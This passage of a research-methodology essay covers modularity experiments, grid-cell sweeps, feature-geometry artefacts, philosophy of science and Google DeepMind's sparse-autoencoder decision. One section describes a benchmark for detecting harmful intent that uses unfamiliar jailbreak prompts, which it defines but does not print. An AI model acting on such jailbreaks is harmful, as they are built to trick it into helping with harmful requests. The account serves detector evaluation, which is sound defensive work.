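A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't refute a conjecture by itself, because the experiment may have been too small. Suppose the researcher decides that a difference under half a standard deviation is too small to matter, and trains 64 networks per arm. The conjecture is then refuted if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between modular and non-modular variation lies entirely below 0.5. With 64 runs per arm, the interval extends about 0.35 on each side of the observed difference, so an observed difference of 0.1 would refute the conjecture, while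 0.3 would leave it open. If the true difference is zero, the experiment has about an 80 per cent chance of refuting the conjecture. With four runs per arm, the interval would extend about 1.7 on each side, which is too wide to settle much.

The other arms help to explain the result. If both kinds of variation raise *M* equally above the fixed goal, then changing the goal has an effect but sharing subtasks doesn't, and the conjecture is still wrong. If the planted networks stay modular and none of the others become modular, then training can keep modules but doesn't find them, which is one of the explanations the retina null result left open. A few planted runs with a fixed goal would show whether the changing goals had preserved the modules or training had been too short to erase them.

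### Reporting every setting

A researcher who tries many settings and describes only the ones that worked can make a rare result look inevitable. Research on grid cells is a well-documented case. Several groups trained networks on path integration, the task of tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. They reported units with hexagonal firing patterns and concluded that the task naturally produces grid cells.

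Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), trained more than 11,000 networks on the task, varying the architecture, the type of unit, the training algorithm and the form of the answer. According to MIT News, nearly 90 per cent learned it, but only about 10 per cent of those showed activity that could count as grid-like. Even that figure is inflated, because a network qualified if a single unit scored above a threshold, and the search concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before.

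The overall share depends on which settings the researchers chose to include, so a breakdown by setting is more informative. Networks trained to output coordinates didn't develop grids, nor did networks whose output units each responded to a simple bump-shaped region of space. The grids came almost entirely from one kind of target, in which a dip surrounds each bump. That shape already favours a regular spacing, and the width the programmer chose for it set the grid's spacing. The shape didn't make the networks any better at path integration.

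One sweep covered 1,086 runs with closely related targets, all within the range where theory predicted grids. Only one run did at least as well as the standard target, and two reruns with identical settings but different random starting points failed. An article describing only the successful run could have misled readers even if every detail was accurate.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that grid cells had appeared exactly where their earlier theory predicted. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, disagreed. They compared trained networks with filtered random noise as a negative control and with networks given the ideal target as a positive control. Networks trained on simple bumps scored no higher than the noise. The theory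 also predicts that units that can't go negative favour hexagons over squares, but switching to such units raised the scores for both patterns, and more for squares.

Part of the dispute is about the range of settings tested. The reply reported that grids were robust for target widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, while Schaeffer and colleagues swept from 8 to 20 and found that the grids often disappeared. Both findings can be true. The two sides also agree that the form of the target matters a great deal, which makes it hard to defend the simple claim that path integration produces grid cells. The conjecture about modularity likewise needs a score for every combination of goal, measure and training method, including those that showed no effect.

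### Comparing with random data

A striking pattern in a trained network may come from the method of analysis. Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, estimated directions for more than 900 concepts in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3. They reported that categories form regular shapes called polytopes and that hierarchies appear as right angles, with the direction for "animal" perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal".

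Golechha, Bushnaq (of the 2022 team) and colleagues checked this in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) by running the original code on material that shouldn't show the pattern. They made up categories filled with unrelated objects and got the same polytopes and right angles. The directions for joy and sadness, which should be roughly opposite, also came out perpendicular. They then replaced the model's table of output word vectors with random numbers, so that nothing in it came from training, and the pattern remained.

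The cause was a step called whitening, which rescales the word vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. If there are at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make all the word vectors perpendicular to one another. Suppose six words, *a* to *f*, have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and someone invents a category containing *a*, *b* and *c*. The category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). The step from the category to *a* is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0). The dot product of these two vectors is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so they are perpendicular even though the category is meaningless.

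Real models have more words than dimensions, but random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 1/√2048, or 0.02. The polytopes are also unsurprising, because in that many dimensions a random point almost never falls inside the shape formed by a few others.

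The control removes the evidence that language models have a geometry of categories, though it doesn't prove that they lack one. Better evidence would have to beat the control's baseline, for example with angles much closer to 90 degrees than random directions produce. Shuffled weights and untrained networks serve as the same kind of control for modularity scores. A researcher needs to run them through the whole analysis, because a control added after the whitening step would not have revealed the problem.

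### Whether exploration needs these rules

A researcher who had to plan every run in advance would try fewer things. Testing one idea with 64 runs in each of four arms means training 256 networks, and in June 2022 the team had ten ideas and one programmer. Early in a project, nobody knows which measure is suitable or how large an effect to expect, so any choice of what result would refute the idea may be arbitrary. Unplanned observations can also be the most useful. Lange and colleagues learned that dropout fills clusters with near-copies only because they looked further into a result that contradicted their prediction.

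The objection is right about exploration, but it doesn't justify treating an exploratory result as established. If a researcher tries 20 independent combinations of measure and setting, none of which has a real effect, the chance that at least one reaches significance at the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the researcher then repeats the best combination with new random starting points and no other changes, the chance of a second false positive is 5 per cent.

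Small trials also exaggerate the effects they find. With four runs per arm, a difference has to reach about 1.7 observed standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, a significant result will typically overstate it more than threefold. A researcher who plans the next experiment around that estimate will use far too few runs, so the number of runs should be based on the smallest difference that matters.

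Schaeffer and colleagues objected to the claim that the grid cells followed from the task, because the cells depended on a target that researchers had designed to produce them. They didn't object to tuning itself, which all deep learning needs. Someone who is only exploring can avoid a similar mistake by recording every run and saying how many came before the one shown. A random control usually takes little extra work, because the analysis code already exists. Golechha and colleagues needed only new word lists and a table of random numbers for theirs.

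The 2022 team could have given each of its ten ideas a quick trial with two arms of four runs, 80 networks in total, and then run the full test on the most promising one. This would have taken 336 networks, compared with 2,560 for a full test of every idea. The quick trials would detect a real effect of half a standard deviation only about one time in ten. That is acceptable if the aim is to find pressures strong enough to shape a large network, but an idea that fails its quick trial could still be right and could be tested later.

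## When to drop a research framing

Dropping a research framing is a larger step than dropping one of ten ideas after a weak trial, because all ten depend on the framing. The 2022 team's framing was that networks can have modules and that something in training selects for them. The null result for changing goals did not rule this out, since noise or a connection cost might still produce modules.

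An argument for leaving a framing would go like this:

1. Tests of its conjectures keep giving ambiguous results.
2. Researchers repair the conjectures after each failure, but the repairs don't lead to predictions that come true.
3. Researchers still disagree about how to measure the central concept.
4. The same people could learn more by working on something else.
5. So they should leave.

The conclusion depends heavily on the comparison with other work. A confused field may still be worth staying in if the alternatives are worse.

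### Ambiguous tests and repairs

The team's ambiguous results were a reason to design better tests before giving up on the framing. The null result of April 2022 had at least four explanations, the posts on flat minima mentioned supporting experiments without giving figures, and the reader's trial with pairs of digits used a score that couldn't detect modules. Weak tests can give ambiguous results even when the concepts are sound, and none of these tests had a positive control. Dorrell and colleagues later got clear answers about modules by calculating in advance which datasets should produce them.

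In 1970, the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge repairs to a theory. He described a research programme as a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a protective belt of assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. Changing the belt is normal. The programme is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts something unexpected that the old version didn't, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions also come true. It is degenerating if its members only adjust it to fit known facts. Repairs also have to follow from the programme's own plan for developing its theory, so adding an unrelated assumption to save a prediction doesn't count.

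The fine-tuning explanation for the null result was theoretically progressive, because it predicted that randomly sampled goals would produce modules. It wasn't empirically progressive, because nobody ran a test that could confirm that prediction. The team's definition of a modular change of goal was worse, because it made no new prediction and removed the difference between goals that share subtasks and goals that don't.

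Other researchers later made more progress with the same hard core, the assumption that identifiable conditions make networks modular. Qian and colleagues derived a penalty from their theory of noise, and the penalty produced modules even without noise. Dorrell and colleagues correctly predicted which pairs of waves a network would store in separate units. Both groups left out changing goals. By Lakatos's criteria, the team's programme had stalled in 2022, but the wider programme was progressive by 2025.

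Paul Feyerabend, another philosopher of science, objected that the criteria set no time limit. If a degenerating programme can recover, its members can always ask for another year. Lakatos accepted that staying with such a programme can be rational, but insisted that its members admit its poor record. He also thought journals could reasonably reject its papers and funders could reasonably refuse it money.

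The history of chemistry shows why a fixed time limit would be risky. In 1815 William Prout suggested that every element's atomic weight is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight of about 35.5 seemed to refute the idea for a century, until physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. A deadline in 1850 would have ended a largely correct programme. However, chemists then could not have separated the two kinds of atom, and weighing chlorine more carefully would not have helped. There is a stronger case for giving a stalled programme more time if its members can name and run a decisive experiment. The 2022 team could have run one, because Kashtan still had the original code.

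### What temperature research had

The premise about measurement has the most support, since measures of modularity disagreed in 2022 and still do. But the history of temperature shows that a science can progress before it has a reliable measure.

Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, explains the problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer is accurate only if mercury expands evenly as it warms. To check this, someone would have to compare mercury's volume with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer they already trust. Early investigators had none, so they began with the sensation of hot and cold. They built instruments that showed only which of two things was hotter, then used these to look for events that always happen at the same temperature. Melting ice and boiling water became the fixed points of numerical scales.

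Investigators then used their improved thermometers to correct the fixed points. They found that the temperature of boiling water depends on the vessel and on how much air the water contains. In 1777 a Royal Society committee recommended putting the thermometer in the steam rather than the water.

In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer without relying on a theory of heat. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree across the whole scale. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance. Experiments on real gases showed how far air thermometers departed from that definition. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration: investigators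 use an imperfect measure to learn enough to correct it.

Modularity research faces the same circular problem but started with fewer advantages:

| | Temperature | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that everyone accepts | Boiling water is hotter than ice | Two unconnected networks, viewed as one system, are more modular than a fully mixed one |
| Fixed points | Melting ice and steam | Planted modules could serve, but the 2022 team didn't use them |
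| Agreement between instruments | Usually the same order, with different numbers | Sometimes different groupings of the same units |
| Practical use before a full theory | Weather records, medicine and brewing | Very little |

The most serious difference between temperature and modularity is in how their instruments disagree. Two thermometers that differ by three degrees will still usually show the same room as the warmer of two. Investigators rejected water as a thermometer fluid partly because it shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4°C, so a water thermometer can put temperatures in the wrong order. Nobody yet knows which measures of modularity have that fault.

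Disagreement between two measures can also lead to better concepts. In the 1760s Joseph Black distinguished temperature from the quantity of heat, after noticing that melting ice absorbs heat without getting warmer. Similarly, grouping units by shared causes and grouping them by shared effects may measure two separate, useful properties.

Thomson's definition of temperature came well over a century after the first numerical scales, so ten weeks without an agreed measure of modularity is little reason to drop the framing. But thermometers improved throughout that time, and people could use them for other things. The lack of a measure becomes a reason to drop a framing when successive attempts at one stop improving. In 2022 the team had proposed a new measure but had not yet run it on a trained network, so it was too early to tell whether their attempts had stopped improving.

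### Google DeepMind's decision about sparse autoencoders

It is hard to judge in advance how a research framing compares with other work. By 2024 much of the interpretability community was working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few directions, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each latent would represent one concept. Someone who left modularity for SAEs would have joined what looked like a much stronger programme.

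In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which included Callum McDougall from the 2022 modularity team, announced that it was making basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare with the latents, so they tested SAEs on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

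The detectors were trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 others from different sources. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to trick a model into helping with a harmful request. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked the model only to repeat it in capital letters. The baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activity with weights fitted to labelled examples. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

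The probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and about 0.999 on new ones. The team had expected detectors based on a few latents to handle new prompts better, because they would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Instead, a detector with one latent couldn't fit the training examples. One with about 20 fitted them and did well on similar prompts but was clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

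The SAEs also seemed to discard relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones. With its lower score on new prompts, the probe would rank about one pair in 20 in the wrong order.

SAEs did help in one way. While inspecting latents, the team noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they removed this clue from the data. Removing it probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

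Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have changed their plans. Other groups had reported poor results when using SAEs to steer models or remove knowledge, and most successes against good baselines involved narrow or contrived tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simple methods could match several apparent advantages of SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, by the same group, described promising results that kept disappearing against stronger baselines. The Google DeepMind team said it might return to SAEs if someone made significant progress on their core faults or if the team found an important and tractable direction.

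Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment didn't test SAEs themselves. Even an SAE that perfectly separated a model's concepts might not give better detectors, because a rule based on a few concepts needn't generalise better than one based on many. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, answered that SAEs ought to help with tasks people care about, and that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had missed the right concepts. But Smith and colleagues had already admitted that, in hindsight, they weren't sure even an ideal SAE should do better. The result is still a good reason to use a linear probe for this task, but it would have been stronger evidence against SAEs in general if the team had first shown that a perfect SAE would pass the test.

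In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gave a harsher account of the team's work and acknowledged significant tactical errors in 2024. The team had spent much of that year improving how accurately and sparsely SAEs reconstructed a model's activity, without knowing how low the error had to be for SAEs to be useful. A modularity project could make the same mistake by trying to raise Q without knowing what value would be useful.

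The team didn't abandon SAEs. That same month, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* presented SAEs for every layer of all ten models in the Gemma 3 family, while confirming that basic SAE research remained a low priority. By mid-2026 the team was publishing on other subjects, including simple agents that look for behavioural differences between models.

Other researchers kept working on SAEs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new kind of SAE in June. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a Stanford web page, mentions a new paper arguing that SAEs can beat simple baselines at steering after all. In October, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reviewed the conflicting results on classification and concluded that the choice of baseline matters, though it may not explain all of the disagreement. Nineteen months after the decision, researchers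 still disagreed about when SAEs were better than simpler methods.

The decision was reasonable anyway, partly because so many others were doing the same work. Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* estimated that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time people worked in this area in 2025. If one team leaves a field that large, the others can still show that leaving was a mistake. The modularity project had one person coding experiments in June 2022, so stopping it could have left nobody to test several questions. There is therefore more reason to run a decisive last experiment in a small field, provided it takes few resources.

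### What different advisers would have said in April 2022

Most advice on research taste is about decisions like the one the team faced after its failed replication. *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* uses the team's work on modules and flat minima as an example. In it, Wentworth argues that most of the value and difficulty is in making vague concepts exact, and that researchers shouldn't assume what the basic parts of a network are. They could instead, for example, change one thing in the training environment and see what changes inside the trained network. Following this advice, the team would have worked on defining a module, as it did later that year.

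A commenter warned that researchers can become so attached to a neat definition that they stop noticing what it leaves out. The commenter also doubted that every concept has a single right definition. Wentworth replied that when a concept has no right definition, it was usually confused from the start. This suggests that repeated failure to define modules would be evidence against the framing and a reason to drop it.

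Nanda's 2025 posts give more attention to speed. *How I Think About My Research Process* separates exploration, when researchers are still looking for good questions, from the later stage of testing hypotheses. The post on mindsets in *My Research Process* recommends asking how to find out as quickly as possible if a direction is doomed. It also recommends written goals and a weekly review, but warns that people who constantly switch projects learn nothing. In April 2022, this advice would have favoured asking Kashtan for the code immediately and planting a modular network in the team's own program. The post on taste, also in *My Research Process*, would have had the team write down its predictions, because researchers tend to become confident long before their intuitions are accurate.

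The team's 2025 policy was stricter than either. Google DeepMind recommends exploring for a period fixed in advance and then looking for an objective task that confirms the insight. Researchers who haven't found one may extend the period once. The team aims for two weeks but says the best length will vary between researchers. The policy also holds toy models to a higher standard because they are so unlike the most capable models. By this standard, the retina project would have needed a convincing link to a practical goal, such as freezing one part of a network, before it began.

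The advisers disagree about whether a concept has to be useful before it is clear. Wentworth's *The Plan* compares alignment research to building a very tall tower, where most experiments should test metals and beams rather than the tower's height. Marks thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, even a vague and approximate version should be useful already. The history of temperature gives each side some support, since people used thermometers long before they had a theory of temperature, but they couldn't get Thomson's definition from thermometers alone.

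Judging everything by practical tasks has drawbacks too. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that methods will survive by beating a baseline, whether or not they explain anything. A reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that open-ended curiosity drives many important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Famous successes are a biased sample, though, because few people remember the curious researchers who found nothing. The Google DeepMind post itself has a better example, a project on the "assistant" character that chatbots adopt. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activity that led to practical tests. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project.

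Nanda's advice was probably better for the 2022 team's first few weeks. The retina task has an obvious modular solution, so the team didn't need a general definition of modules to plant that solution and see whether it survived. Wentworth's advice would have mattered more once the team moved to tasks where nobody knows the modules in advance.

### How short programmes affect the decision

Ten weeks of part-time work comes to only 20 working days each if members work two days a week, and two weeks of full-time exploration would use half of them. Nanda points out that feedback on whether a research idea was good can take months, so a short programme will often end before its members have any basis for deciding whether to drop a framing. They stop because time runs out, as the 2021 camp team did, or continue because someone funds them, as the Centre for Effective Altruism did for the 2022 team,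 but neither event shows whether the framing is good.

The need to publish further reduces the time for experiments. *How I Think About My Research Process* recommends that researchers start writing a month before a conference deadline, which would leave about six of the ten weeks for experiments. It also warns that people who aim for acceptance from the start may choose questions that look good over important ones. A new theory is easier to finish on time than a careful replication, which may partly explain why the team had more theories than results. But the team did publish its null result promptly, though it could have moved to another topic without reporting it.

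A project is harder to resume after members leave, because they take with them details that seemed too minor to publish, such as how often the goals alternated. The team published a list of ten proposals, but such a list doesn't replace that knowledge. The reader's digit-pair trial tested a small version of one proposal. Someone who takes up such a proposal has to build the program from scratch, usually without a mentor or funding, and the team didn't say which experiment mattered most.

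Newcomers are also poorly placed to judge a framing. *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, addressed to a research mentoring programme, argues that alignment researchers need to be exceptionally good at the philosophy of science because their field has no established paradigm. *My Research Process* suggests that choosing problems takes longer to learn than designing experiments, because the feedback is slower. Programmes could schedule a review halfway through with an experienced researcher from outside the project, who would have less reason to defend the original idea. The team would still have time to run one more experiment.

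### A stopping rule

A team can write the necessary record on one page before its first experiment:

- the assumption it will keep for now, and the assumptions it is willing to change
- one result that would count against the conjecture, and one that would support it
- the measure, with a known case that the measure must detect
- the best alternative project, and roughly how many people already work on it
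- the date of the first review and the name of an outside reviewer.

For small networks, the review could come after two weeks of full-time work or halfway through a part-time programme. The team continues if a prediction it wrote down has come true, or if its measure passes a check the measure previously failed. Otherwise, the team gets one extension of the same length to run a single named experiment. If the experiment produces neither result, the team drops the framing.

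A test with a failed control isn't evidence against the framing, but the time it took still counts toward the decision to drop it. If the team stops for that reason, it should report that the conjecture is untested. It can also stop early if the alternative framing has become clearly better.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why one extension is a sensible limit. Suppose one framing in five is good, and that at each review a good framing has a 60 per cent chance of appearing to make progress and a bad one has a 20 per cent chance. With one review, a team keeps 60 per cent of good framings and 20 per cent of bad ones. An extension gives framings that fail the first review a second one, which raises these figures to 84 and 36 per cent. The team then keeps about 2.7 extra bad framings for every extra good one. With a second extension, it keeps about 5.3 more bad framings for every additional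 good one. These ratios would be worse if the reviews shared the same faulty measure. A field with very few researchers might accept a higher ratio, since nobody else would pick up a good idea that a team had dropped.

When a team drops a framing, it should publish the code, every setting and the score of every run, including failures. It should say which assumption it no longer believes, or that it just ran out of time, and what result would make it return to the framing. It should also propose one follow-up experiment rather than ten, with an estimated cost and a prediction for each possible outcome. For the retina project, that experiment would be a rerun of Kashtan's original code.
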